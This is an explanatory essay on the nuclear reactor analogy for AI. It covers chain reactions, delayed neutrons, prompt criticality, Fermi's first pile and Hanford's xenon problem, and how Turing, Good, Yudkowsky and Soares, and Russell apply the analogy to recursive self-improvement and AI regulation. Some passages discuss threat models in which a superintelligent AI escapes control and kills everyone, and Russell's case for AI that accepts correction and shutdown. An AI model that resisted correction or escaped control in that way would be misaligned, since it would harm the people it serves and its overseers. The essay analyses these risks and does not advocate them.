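# Nuclear reactors as an analogy for AI: criticality, runaway feedback and engineered reliability

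## What is being compared, and who compares it

People often compare AI to nuclear reactors when they argue about its safety. A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which each event sets off more events of the same kind, and engineers have spent more than eighty years learning to control such reactions. Some people who work on AI, or worry about it, think AI development could also become a chain reaction once AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Others borrow the nuclear industry's standards for how well people should understand a machine before they switch it on, or how rarely it may fail.

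The comparison concerns reactors, not nuclear weapons. The physics is largely the same, but a bomb's designers want the reaction to run away before the material blows itself apart, while a reactor's designers want it to hold steady for months. People easily confuse the two because nuclear weapons are also a popular comparison for AI. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, from the research group AI Impacts, tries to clear this up. In 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as potent. That jump is separate from the reactor analogy, which is about what happens in a single pile of uranium as people add material to it. Little happens for a long time, but past a certain size, the chain reaction proceeds much faster than the human actions that assembled the pile.

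### Fission and the parts of a reactor

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei. This process, called fission, releases heat and two or three new neutrons. Some escape from the reactor, some are absorbed by other materials, and some split more uranium nuclei. The multiplication factor, written k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another fission.

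The reaction shrinks if k is below 1, holds steady if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1. Suppose the first round has a thousand fissions and each round causes the next. If k is 0.9, the second round has 900 fissions, the third has 810, and after fifty repetitions the number is down to about five. If k is 1, every round has a thousand. If k is 1.1, fifty repetitions raise the number to more than 117,000. Physicists call these three states subcritical, critical and supercritical. A working power reactor runs at k = 1 most of the time, and its operators move k slightly above or below 1 to change the power.

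A reactor's moderator is a light material, usually water or graphite, that slows neutrons down. Neutrons leave a fission at thousands of kilometers per second, and slow ones are far more likely to split uranium-235, so the moderator promotes the reaction despite its name. Control rods contain a neutron absorber such as boron or cadmium. Pushing them in lowers k and pulling them out raises it. The coolant carries heat away from the fuel, and in a power plant that heat makes the steam that drives the turbines. The coolant has to keep flowing after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split nuclei keep giving off heat. In most power reactors the same water serves as both moderator and coolant.

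### AI that improves AI, and alignment

On the AI side, the counterpart of the chain reaction is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes later AI systems better, with or without human help. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on the subject, uses the term very broadly. It includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether a system edits its own files or builds an entirely new system. It also includes gains that quickly die out.

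By that definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening. The paper's examples include AI that found better optimization algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code of new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. These examples don't show whether the process can sustain or accelerate itself, because fissions also cause other fissions in a subcritical pile, where the chain reaction can't sustain itself.

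Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. As Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, this is hard partly because engineers let a training procedure adjust billions of numbers instead of writing a language model's behavior line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what behavior they will produce. A reactor differs in one respect, because it may do something its operators did not expect but has no goals to pursue.

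### Three claims under one analogy

People who bring up reactors in a discussion of AI may be making any of three claims:

- The threshold claim: AI progress may cross a point beyond which it feeds itself.
- The understanding claim: people should understand a dangerous process before they run it.
- The reliability claim: AI should meet standards like those that regulators set for nuclear plants.

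The three claims often appear together, but the threshold claim is a prediction about growth, while the other two are about what people ought to do.

If AI research crossed a threshold so gradually that developers had years to watch it happen, could stop at any time and could undo whatever went wrong, the threshold claim would be true, but trial and error would still be a tolerable way to learn. A limit on accidents per year would also not be an obvious standard for a transition that happens once.

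The understanding claim does not depend on the threshold claim. Even if there were no threshold, a company that built an AI system far more capable than its own staff through steady human effort would still have every reason to know in advance how the system would behave. The understanding claim does not imply the reliability claim either. Enrico Fermi's team relied on its calculations when it ran the first reactor in 1942 and set no numerical limit on the chance of an accident, and a person might think that good enough for a single experiment.

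The reliability claim does not depend on the other two. Drug regulators approve some medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show how often they help and how often they harm. A regulator could similarly set a maximum rate of fatal errors for an AI system that dispatches ambulances, and count the errors. That limit would make sense even if the system never improved itself and its inner workings stayed obscure.

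So evidence about one claim may not be evidence about another. If someone showed that AI research runs into steeply diminishing returns, that would weaken the threshold claim but not the other two.

### The history of the analogy

The comparison is almost as old as the reactor. The British mathematician Alan Turing used it in the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test of machine intelligence (Turing, 1950). He was answering an objection from Ada Lovelace, who had written about Charles Babbage's calculating engines a century earlier, that a machine can only do what we tell it to. Turing pictured a person injecting an idea into a machine, which responds a little and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the machine to an atomic pile (the early word for a reactor) below critical size, where a neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that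 dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would very likely grow until it destroyed the pile.

Turing then applied this to minds. He thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A fairly small proportion are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical but did not answer. He acknowledged that this proved little, and described the passage and a neighboring comparison of the mind to an onion as "recitations tending to produce belief."

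In Turing's version, ideas multiply inside one mind. A supercritical mind produces a theory rather than a better mind, so his version is at most related to the threshold claim. A few pages later, Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, though still able to some extent to predict its behavior. This remark bears on the understanding claim, but he presented it as a feature of such machines, not as a danger.

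The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the missing loop in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion." He was in favor of it, and wrote in his article's opening sentence, reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early. But he said it would be the last invention people need ever make only provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control, a condition that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes in full in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Good also thought it more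 probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The reactor vocabulary helps to locate a gap in Good's argument. Good shows that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better. If each improvement were half as large as the one before, the improvements would continue forever, but their sum would never exceed twice the first. Each machine would be better than its designer, yet there would be no explosion. An explosion requires each improvement to make possible another at least as large, which his definition doesn't establish.

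Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, connected Good's loop to Turing's pile in a chapter he drafted around 2006 for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky (2008) retold the story of the 1942 experiment as a loose parallel and drew two lessons from it. The first is that people should not judge the speed of a future AI by the speed of AI research. Physicists took years to build the first pile, but once it existed it reacted on the timescale of neutrons. The second is that there is a huge difference between a self-improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006, even though the builders cross from one to the other by adding material slowly and steadily.

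Yudkowsky was more guarded in November 2008, during an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he called the analogy "inexact" because a uranium pile repeats the same event over and over, whereas a programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Every round therefore needs a new discovery, and discoveries cannot be counted in a common unit. He still thought that if self-improvements triggered one another regularly enough, an observer could ignore the details and ask what the AI's average multiplication factor was.

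In the comments, a reader named Tyrrell argued that Fermi's position was closer to Hanson's than to Yudkowsky's. Fermi used a powerful model to predict that something would happen at a particular layer of the pile. In the debate, Hanson claimed to have a model, while Yudkowsky warned against trusting models too much. Another reader thought Hanson's model, a rough line through several historical events, was nothing like Fermi's precise mechanism, but conceded that Yudkowsky had not produced a mathematical or physical model either. On that reading, the story only makes a sudden takeoff plausible. This seems right, because the number 1.0006 came from a measurement on a real pile, and in 2008 nobody had an equivalent measurement for AI.

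The best-known version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. It argues that a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if anybody built it with anything like present methods. According to Kraus, the book compares alignment with safety engineering in three unforgiving fields: space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. The reactor comparison is meant to show that a self-amplifying process can move faster than people can react and that the margin for error may be narrow.

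Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement clearly separates the threshold claim from the understanding claim. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* presents the threshold claim. Adding a little more uranium moves k smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, and the pile behaves quite differently even though the neutrons hit no harder. Yudkowsky and Soares see something similar in the human brain, which resembles a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. They think AI will probably cross such thresholds, though they admit that nobody knows where these lie. Their conclusion doesn't depend on thresholds, however. It requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly. A threshold would mainly reduce the warning time.

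The argument depends more on the claim about understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* that with the 1942 reactor, "disaster was avoided by understanding, not by safety theater." They argue that inspectors and rulebooks would not have helped much if nobody had known what was going on inside the bricks. They consider procedures close to worthless without a theory behind them, so they disagree somewhat with people who want AI to copy the nuclear industry's procedures.

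In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* they answer yes, and write that analogies "only apply in narrow ways." One difference could make AI the easier problem. Nobody can choose the physics of a reactor, but people who understood AI well enough could choose a good deal about how it thinks. They add that nobody is anywhere near that level of understanding. Another important difference makes AI harder, because the world can learn from a nuclear accident, while they expect only one attempt at superintelligence.

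Their longer list of differences, though, compares AI with nuclear weapons, not power plants. Some of the differences also apply to reactors, which are not smarter than their operators, do not copy themselves and make no plans, but others, such as world leaders' shared fear of nuclear war, do not. Kraus objects that the list is itself another analogy and can be answered in the same way, since nuclear weapons evolved from lethal explosives and AI has so far evolved mostly from comparatively harmless chat assistants. Kraus warns that historical comparisons can both inform and mislead people about a technology with no clear precedent.

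Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has used nuclear comparisons for a different purpose. In a New York Times article, Russell (2019) used one to make a point about how AI should be designed. He compared the difference between controlled and uncontrolled AI to the difference between nuclear power and nuclear explosions, and argued for machines that remain uncertain about what humans want and therefore accept correction and let people switch them off.

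Since then Russell has turned to regulation. In a newspaper interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argued that the acceptable chance of human extinction must be well below the acceptable chance of a meltdown, and that today's AI systems fall far short. NDTV reported that he urged governments at an AI summit to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. In a June 2026 Guardian column, according to the news site AInauten, he pointed to early signs of recursive self-improvement and asked for licensing and minimum safety standards before companies build and release frontier AI, comparable to the rules for nuclear power, aircraft or buildings. The threshold claim gives him a reason for urgency, but the standard does not depend on it, since aircraft and buildings have no chain reaction.

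Others have since made the reliability claim on its own. In October 2026, a former safety lead at OpenAI called for regulating AI like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy" (several safeguards where one might do) and slow, careful planning before each release of a frontier model (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

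## How neutrons multiply in a reactor and why operators have time to react

A chain reaction grows whenever k is above 1, but the growth can be slow enough for one person to control by hand or too fast for any machine to intervene. The speed depends on k and on how long each round of fissions takes. In a reactor, the small share of neutrons that are released late largely determines that time.

### From one generation to the next

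Count only the neutrons that cause fissions. If a pile starts with N₀ of them, the next generation has N₀ × k, the one after that has N₀ × k², and after n generations the number is

N = N₀ × kⁿ

When k is close to 1, the neutron population stays almost the same from one generation to the next. With Yudkowsky's two values, a thousand neutrons become 1,000.6 on average if k is 1.0006, and 999.4 if k is 0.9994. These small changes compound, so the population doubles in about 1,155 generations at 1.0006 and halves in about the same number at 0.9994. After 10,000 generations, the first pile has about 400,000 neutrons and the second has two or three.

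Engineers usually describe a reactor by its distance from critical, which they call reactivity and write as ρ = (k − 1)/k. *Die kontrollierte Kettenreaktion* (Aste, 2012), a German introduction to the subject, derives reactivity from the rates at which a reactor produces and loses neutrons, as production minus loss, divided by production. Reactivity is zero in a critical reactor, negative in a subcritical one and positive in a supercritical one. Near k = 1 it almost equals k − 1, so the two piles have reactivities of about +0.0006 and −0.0006.

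### Why a subcritical pile levels off

A real subcritical pile always contains some neutrons, because a few uranium nuclei are always splitting on their own and operators often add a stronger neutron source. The formula leaves out these sources, so it predicts that the number of neutrons eventually falls to zero.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), a training handbook for people who run nuclear facilities, works through a case in which k is 0.6 and a source adds 100 neutrons every generation. The first generation has 100 neutrons. These produce 60 more, and the source adds another 100, so the second generation has 160. The next three generations have 196, 218 and 231, and the total eventually levels off at 250. At that level, the reactor loses 40% of its neutrons, or 100, each generation, and the source replaces them.

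In general, if the source adds S neutrons per generation, the level settles where N = kN + S, which gives

N = S/(1 − k)

Groh (2004), in *Supplement to Chapter 9 of Reactor Physics Fundamentals*, describes this as amplification with a gain of 1/(1 − k). The gain is 2.5 when k is 0.6, 100 when k is 0.99 and about 1,700 when k is 0.9994. When k is exactly 1, the source makes the population climb steadily without levelling off. When k is above 1, the population grows exponentially, even without the source.

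Operators use this to find the critical point before they reach it. As k approaches 1, the neutron count rises toward infinity, which is hard to read off a graph, so they plot its reciprocal, which falls toward zero. In the handbook's example, the instruments register 50 counts per second before the operators move the control rods, 120 after they withdraw them 8 inches, 192 after 10 inches and 500 after 12. Extending the line through the reciprocals to zero puts the critical point at about 13 inches. Fermi's team did something similar as it stacked the layers of the first pile.

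The method is slow because the neutron count typically needs a minute or two to settle after each step, and longer near the critical point. Until it settles, a rising count may come from a subcritical pile still approaching a steady level or from a supercritical pile, which has no steady level to reach.

Operators also need enough neutrons to measure. If a reactor has been off for a long time, its own neutrons may be too few for the instruments to detect. Operators could then pull the rods past the critical point without noticing, and by the time the instruments registered anything, power could be rising too fast to control. The U.S. Department of Energy gives this as a reason for installing a neutron source before startup.

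### The neutrons that arrive late

More than 99% of the neutrons from fission, called prompt neutrons, appear within about a ten-trillionth of a second. The rest are called delayed neutrons. They come from a few kinds of fragments of the split nucleus, known as precursors, which undergo radioactive decay some time later and then emit a neutron.

Bromine-87 is the longest-lived precursor, with a half-life of about 56 seconds. Only 2.6% of its decays release a neutron, according to Aste. Physicists knew of 382 precursors by 2001, Aste also notes. Engineers sort them into six groups by half-life, from about a quarter of a second to nearly a minute.

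The share of delayed neutrons, β, is about 0.65% for uranium-235, and they arrive about 13 seconds late on average. *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* (1993), a volume of the U.S. Department of Energy's handbook, gives a share of only 0.21% for plutonium-239. Ordinary power reactors make plutonium as they run, so their β can fall from about 0.70% to 0.55% as the fuel ages.

A simple average gives a first idea of how much these few neutrons matter. A prompt generation, from one fission to the next, takes about a thousandth of a second in some reactors. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text for a Canadian reactor design, combines the two kinds of neutron as follows:

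0.9935 × 0.001 s + 0.0065 × 13 s = 0.085 s

Nearly all of the 0.085 seconds comes from the delayed neutrons. The U.S. Department of Energy does the same calculation for a reactor whose prompt generations are twenty times shorter, using a delay of 12.5 seconds, and still gets 0.081 seconds.

Prompt neutrons can't make the chain reaction grow without the delayed ones because there aren't quite enough of them. In each generation, prompt neutrons alone multiply by k × (1 − β). If k is 1.0006, that comes to about 0.994, so the pile is subcritical on prompt neutrons alone.

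A single delayed neutron starts a chain of prompt fissions that fades within about a second, just as 100 neutrons would fade in the handbook's reactor without a source. Before it fades, the chain contains about 170 neutrons in total and produces about 1.1 new precursors. After 13 seconds on average, each precursor releases a neutron that starts another chain. The delayed neutrons therefore act like the source in a subcritical pile, and this source grows by about 10% every 13 seconds. The prompt chains can't grow faster than this source, because each one dies out and only a delayed neutron can start another.

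For any reactivity below β, each precursor leads to β/(β − ρ) new ones. From this follows a simple formula for the time in which the power grows by a factor of e, or about 2.718. Engineers call that time the reactor period, T:

T = 13 s × (β − ρ)/ρ

This is called the one-group formula because it treats all the precursors as a single group with the same average delay. It does not include the prompt generation time. When ρ is much smaller than β, the formula simplifies to 13 s × β/ρ. BYU's *Lecture 17 notes* use that version with a delay of 12.8 seconds and find a period of 83 seconds for k = 1.001.

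Part of the response is fast. If an operator suddenly raises k from 1 to 1.0006, every prompt chain becomes about 10% longer, so the power jumps by about 10% within about a second. After this "prompt jump", the precursors limit how fast the power can rise.

### The first pile's numbers

Fermi (1952) reported in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that k was about 1.0006 once his team had removed all the neutron-absorbing cadmium. The reactivity was therefore about 0.0006, less than a tenth of β, and the one-group formula gives a period of 128 seconds. The neutron population doubles in 0.693 times that period, or about 89 seconds.

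Fermi wrote that with all the cadmium out, the neutron intensity doubled roughly every minute. The usual account, found in both *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* and the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a slower rate, with the intensity doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes. Those fourteen doublings multiply the intensity by 2¹⁴, or about 16,000.

The formula's doubling time of 89 seconds is somewhat too long because the precursors don't all take 13 seconds to decay. While the power is rising, the long-lived precursors decaying at any moment formed when there were fewer fissions, so the short-lived ones contribute more than their usual share of delayed neutrons. For rising power, the U.S. Department of Energy recommends a decay rate equivalent to a delay of about 10 seconds, which reduces the doubling time to 68 seconds. A calculation with all six precursor groups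 gives about 76 seconds, which is reasonably close to Fermi's "every minute", especially since he gave k only as "about" 1.0006.

The two-minute doubling time may come from a confusion of terms. Fermi also stated that the pile's "relaxation time" was about two minutes with the cadmium out. Physicists normally use that term for the time the intensity takes to grow by a factor of e, and the six-group calculation gives 110 seconds for that, close to Fermi's figure. But *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official U.S. account of the bomb project, explains "relaxation time" as the time the intensity takes to double. Anyone who applied that explanation to Fermi's figure would get a doubling time of two minutes.

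This isn't certain. If the last rod was still partly in during the famous run, k would have been lower, and a k of about 1.0004 does give a doubling every two minutes. But a k of 1.0006 and a two-minute doubling time can't both be right, because in 28 minutes at 1.0006 the reaction would have grown about four-million-fold, not 16,000-fold. Whether the doubling time was one minute or two, the operators had plenty of time to react.

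The operators would have had almost no time to react if every neutron had been prompt. With a generation time of a millisecond, the pile's reaction rate would have doubled every 1,155 generations, or about 1.2 seconds, and grown 16,000-fold in about 16 seconds. The *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004) points out that no such reactor exists, but the comparison shows how much of the operators' time to react comes from the 0.65% of neutrons that are delayed.

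The first pile's safety rods took about two seconds to go in, and its motor-driven regulating rod took about 20. After the prompt jump, the pile's neutron population grew by less than 20% in 20 seconds. With the same k but only prompt neutrons, it would have grown more than 160,000-fold before the regulating rod was fully in.

Fermi found the reaction easy to hold steady by hand, so the team hardly used the automatic controller it had built. An operator pulled out the last cadmium strip, waited a few minutes for the intensity to reach the desired level, and pushed the strip back to about the critical position. After that, the operator only had to move it a centimeter or two occasionally, mostly to compensate for changes in air pressure. With one of the strips one centimeter from the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours, which corresponds to a k of roughly 1.000006.

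### Prompt criticality

All of this depends on prompt neutrons being unable to sustain the chain reaction alone. They become able to when k × (1 − β) reaches 1, which happens when the reactivity equals β. For uranium-235, k is then about 1.0065. A reactor in this state is prompt critical, and at any higher k the chain reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons from the precursors.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that some effect unknown to Fermi had raised k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could throw in emergency cadmium. At 1.02, the reactivity is about three times β. The prompt neutrons alone multiply by 1.02 × 0.9935, or about 1.013, every millisecond, so they double in 52 generations, or about a twentieth of a second. In the two seconds that the safety rods needed, the intensity would have grown more than a hundred-billion-fold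 by this calculation, though the heat would have wrecked the pile first.

The table compares several values of k for uranium-235 in a pile where each prompt generation lasts a millisecond. The doubling times come from the full one-group equations, because the short formula leaves out the prompt generation time and wrongly gives a period of zero when the reactivity reaches β.

| k | Reactivity as a share of β | Doubling time | Doubling time if all neutrons were prompt |
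|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 9% | 90 s | 1.2 s |
| 1.003 | 46% | 11 s | 0.23 s |
| 1.006 | 92% | 1.6 s | 0.12 s |
| 1.01 | 152% | 0.20 s | 0.07 s |
| 1.02 | 302% | 0.05 s | 0.035 s |

From the first row to the last, k rises by about 2%, and the doubling time falls by a factor of about 1,700. Delayed neutrons slow the growth greatly at k = 1.0006 but hardly at all at k = 1.02. The one-group equations overestimate the doubling time in the middle of the table. At k = 1.003, they give eleven seconds, while a calculation with all six groups of delayed neutrons gives between five and six seconds.

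The U.S. Department of Energy stresses that the reactor period changes smoothly as the reactivity passes β, the point of prompt criticality. This makes prompt criticality a different sort of threshold from k = 1, which separates reactions that die out from those that grow. Near prompt criticality, growth that was already under way becomes too fast to manage, and the danger begins somewhat before the reactivity reaches β.

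In normal operation, operators therefore keep reactivity far below β, the level at which a reactor becomes prompt critical. According to the handbook, a reactor that merely approaches prompt criticality is likely to suffer damage, and if it reaches that point, its power could rise by several thousand percent in under a second. Engineers measure reactivity in dollars, with one dollar equal to β. The first pile had a maximum reactivity of about nine cents, or 9% of β.

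A reactor beyond prompt criticality can destroy itself. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) describes such a system as "explosive," and Yudkowsky and Soares write that a reactor explodes if it goes 0.65% further. These are fair warnings, but the reactor doesn't become an atomic bomb. In a bomb, as Aste explains, a generation lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second and each fission causes about two more. Fermi's pile at k = 1.02 would have doubled about five million times more slowly. It would have melted, burned or pushed itself apart long before it released anything like a bomb's energy.

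Physicists could not study a chain reaction sustained by prompt neutrons alone until early 1945, when Los Alamos had enough enriched material. *Critical Assemblies* (2021) notes that every earlier reactor had run on delayed neutrons. Today operators deliberately make a few research reactors prompt critical. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, cites TRIGA reactors, whose specially designed fuel lets operators produce short, intense pulses. The fuel loses reactivity as it heats up, which ends each pulse faster than any operator could.

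## What Fermi's team knew before the first pile ran

Fermi's team kept the first pile so close to critical by forecasting how big it had to be, to within about a layer of bricks, and stopping construction at that size. Yudkowsky and Soares judge AI developers by the standard of that forecast. The forecast came from more than a year of measurements, and checks that continued until the last layer was in place, as well as from theory.

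### Measuring piles too small to run

The team first built thirty smaller piles, none big enough to sustain a chain reaction, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). In his report on the experiment, Fermi explains how the team used three such piles to test the materials for the full-sized one. Each was a block of graphite and uranium about 2.5 meters wide and just over 3 meters tall, with neutron sources near the bottom. The neutrons became scarcer as they spread upward, because some escaped through the sides and the materials absorbed others. Fissions replaced some of the lost neutrons, so the better a block multiplied neutrons, the more slowly their number fell with height.

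The team placed indium foils at several heights, let the neutrons make them radioactive and counted the decays. With one brand of graphite, the neutron intensity fell by a factor of e every 62.7 centimeters. From this the team calculated that k would be 1.032 in a pile so large that no neutrons escaped. A purer graphite raised the distance to 64.5 centimeters and k to 1.039. Replacing uranium oxide with uranium metal raised the distance to 71.1 centimeters and k to about 1.07.

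A real pile loses neutrons through its surface, but the share that escapes falls as the pile grows, because volume increases faster than surface area. The team could calculate the size at which the number of escaping neutrons would exactly equal the surplus. The physicist Samuel Allison recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* that by May 1942 the team was sure that enough of the same material would sustain a chain reaction. It spent much of the rest of the year waiting for industry to deliver graphite and uranium by the ton.

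After the full-sized pile had run, Fermi concluded that the true values of k were probably 0.003 or 0.004 higher than those measured in the small piles. That difference is at least five times the 0.0006 by which the full-sized pile exceeded critical, and about half of β, the distance from critical to prompt critical.

The team's main worry was that the pile might not run at all. It planned to build a complete sphere, and it hung a square balloon around the site so that it could pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons. It needed neither the full sphere nor the balloon. According to the U.S. Government's official account, the pile went critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. A rough calculation from Fermi's dimensions suggests that a complete sphere of similar materials would have had a k of about 1.008 with all the cadmium out, which is beyond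 prompt critical. The team never came near that level because it took measurements as the pile grew.

### Forecasting the critical layer

Every night the team left an indium foil near the center of the unfinished pile, and every morning they measured the foil's radioactivity. The uranium's own spontaneous fissions supplied the neutrons.

The team divided the square of the pile's radius by the neutron count at its center. Even in a lattice whose k would be exactly 1 at infinite size, the count grows with the square of the radius. Plotting only the reciprocal of the count, as reactor operators do, would have mixed this growth with the effect of a k above 1. If k at infinite size was exactly 1, the team's ratio would stay constant as they added layers. If k was above 1, the ratio would fall, reaching zero at the critical size.

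The first four columns below come from Fermi's measurements. The last column shows where a straight line through each row and the row above it would reach zero.

| Layers | Counts per minute | Effective radius (cm) | Radius² ÷ count | Forecast critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 128 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 200 | 270 | 48 |
| 33 | 345 | 248 | 178 | 48 |
| 41 | 850 | 288 | 98 | 51 |
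| 47 | 1,940 | 317 | 52 | 54 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 332 | 25 | 55 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 344 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi drew a curve through all the points and found that it reached zero at about layer 56. The straight-line forecasts of the critical layer started too low and rose as the pile grew, so anyone relying on them would have expected the pile to go critical sooner than it did, which is the safer mistake. The forecasts also became more accurate as the pile neared criticality, when accuracy mattered most, and the last one was for a point only two layers ahead.

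Well before the critical layer, the team put cadmium strips into the pile and took them out only once a day, with precautions, to check its progress. Any one strip could keep the finished pile subcritical. Herbert Anderson, who led the night shift, had agreed with Fermi to stop at a particular layer, though he knew he could have been the first person to run a chain reaction if he kept going. (He later remembered it as the 51st layer, but Fermi's report puts the last one at 57.) On the night of December 1, his crew finished the layer, confirmed that the pile would go critical with the rods out, locked the rods in place and left.

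### December 2, 1942

The next morning, Fermi stood with the instruments on a balcony overlooking the squash court, while the physicist George Weil worked the last control rod by hand from the floor. At 10:37 Fermi told Weil to pull the rod out until 13 feet of it remained in the pile. A pen traced the neutron intensity on paper. Fermi said this step would not be enough to sustain a chain reaction and pointed to where on the graph the line would level off, which it did a few minutes later.

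Weil pulled the rod out another foot, then six inches, then further still, and the pen rose and levelled off each time. Albert Wattenberg, another member of the team, recalled in Time that the pen always stopped at the value Fermi had predicted for that rod position. Fermi had prepared a chart and worked out each step on a small slide rule. Anderson saw a good deal of showmanship in this, which he thought was meant to demonstrate how thoroughly Fermi understood the pile.

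It also tested the theory. The position of the rod determined k, and k determined where the neutron level would settle. If Fermi had been wrong about either relationship, the pen would have stopped in the wrong place while the pile was still subcritical and an error would be harmless.

At 11:35 an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile with a crash that startled everyone. Somebody had set the rod's trigger level too low, and Fermi suggested breaking for lunch.

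In the afternoon the team reset the rod and resumed. At 3:20 Weil withdrew the control rod six inches, and the pen levelled off again. Five minutes later Fermi asked him to withdraw it another foot and predicted that this time the line would keep climbing. He calculated the rate of rise three times over the next few minutes. The rate stayed constant, which meant the growth was exponential, so he announced that the reaction was self-sustaining. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's account, the run ended at 3:53, when Fermi ordered an emergency rod back in. According to Fermi's own report, the automatic safety device stopped it. The pile had reached about half a watt.

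### The argument for understanding first

The experiment looks reckless today. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that it had no containment building, inspector or rulebook. High school dropouts waiting to be drafted stacked the bricks. Arthur Compton, who hosted the project in Chicago, did not ask the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. James Conant, a senior wartime research official, is said to have turned white when he found out.

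Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the safe outcome to Fermi knowing in advance that the growth would be exponential, that some neutrons arrive late and that going much past critical would be disastrous. Someone who knew none of this, and kept stacking bricks to see whether anything profitable happened, might have left the pile running overnight. They say AI developers are much closer to that person's position than to Fermi's.

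Their list leaves out the safeguards the team had. Besides Weil's rod, the pile had automatic safety rods and a weighted emergency rod held back by a rope. Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope, and three men waited on a platform above the pile with buckets of cadmium solution. Crawford Greenewalt, who observed on behalf of the chemical company DuPont, said the physicists thought an accident exceedingly unlikely but wanted to take every precaution they could.

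The safeguards still depended on the theory. The two-second safety rods were fast enough only because delayed neutrons kept the reaction growing slowly, which the team knew beforehand. So the example supports Yudkowsky and Soares's low opinion of procedures without understanding. It doesn't show that understanding makes safeguards unnecessary, and they don't quite claim that. They concede that Fermi could have been wrong, that an unknown effect at higher intensity might have ruined part of Chicago, and that the experiment may have been defensible only because of the war and because it could not have killed everyone.

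### Xenon at Hanford

Such an effect appeared less than two years later, though it slowed the reaction instead of speeding it up. The B reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, was built to make plutonium for bombs and went critical on the night of September 26, 1944. Its designers relied on measurements taken at or near zero power. Bankoff recalls in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004) that their estimate of the fuel needed to reach criticality was nearly right.

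*Hanford and History* (Rhodes, 2006) uses Greenewalt's diary to recount what happened next. Early the next morning, the operators raised the power to 9 megawatts, and the reactivity started to fall. By the evening the chain reaction had died. At about one in the morning it began to revive. The engineers searched for water leaks and found none, and when they raised the power again, the same thing happened.

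By September 29 the physicist John Wheeler had the explanation. Fission produces iodine-135, half of which decays within 6.6 hours into xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons extraordinarily well. As the reactor ran, xenon built up until it stopped the chain reaction. Once the reactor was off, the xenon decayed with a half-life of about nine hours, and the reaction could start again. The Chicago pile had also made xenon, but it never ran above 200 watts, so it made far too little to notice.

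Wheeler had considered this kind of problem in advance. Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist who worked with him, describes the calculation in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock’s Interview (1986)*. Wheeler had worked out that a fission product would cause trouble only if its tendency to absorb neutrons, measured in units called barns, exceeded about 150,000. The strongest absorber anyone knew of had about 50,000 barns, but xenon-135 turned out to have about 3.5 million. Babcock and Wheeler had also looked for signs of such a poison at a reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but its operators had not calibrated their instruments well enough to tell, and the two men let the matter drop.

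Loading more fuel solved the problem. The design needed about 1,500 fuel channels, but the reactor had about 2,000, and according to Bankoff the power held steady once the operators had loaded around 1,950 of them. Bankoff thinks the reactor might have been useless without the spare channels. Babcock thought it would have run at perhaps 100 megawatts instead of the planned 250.

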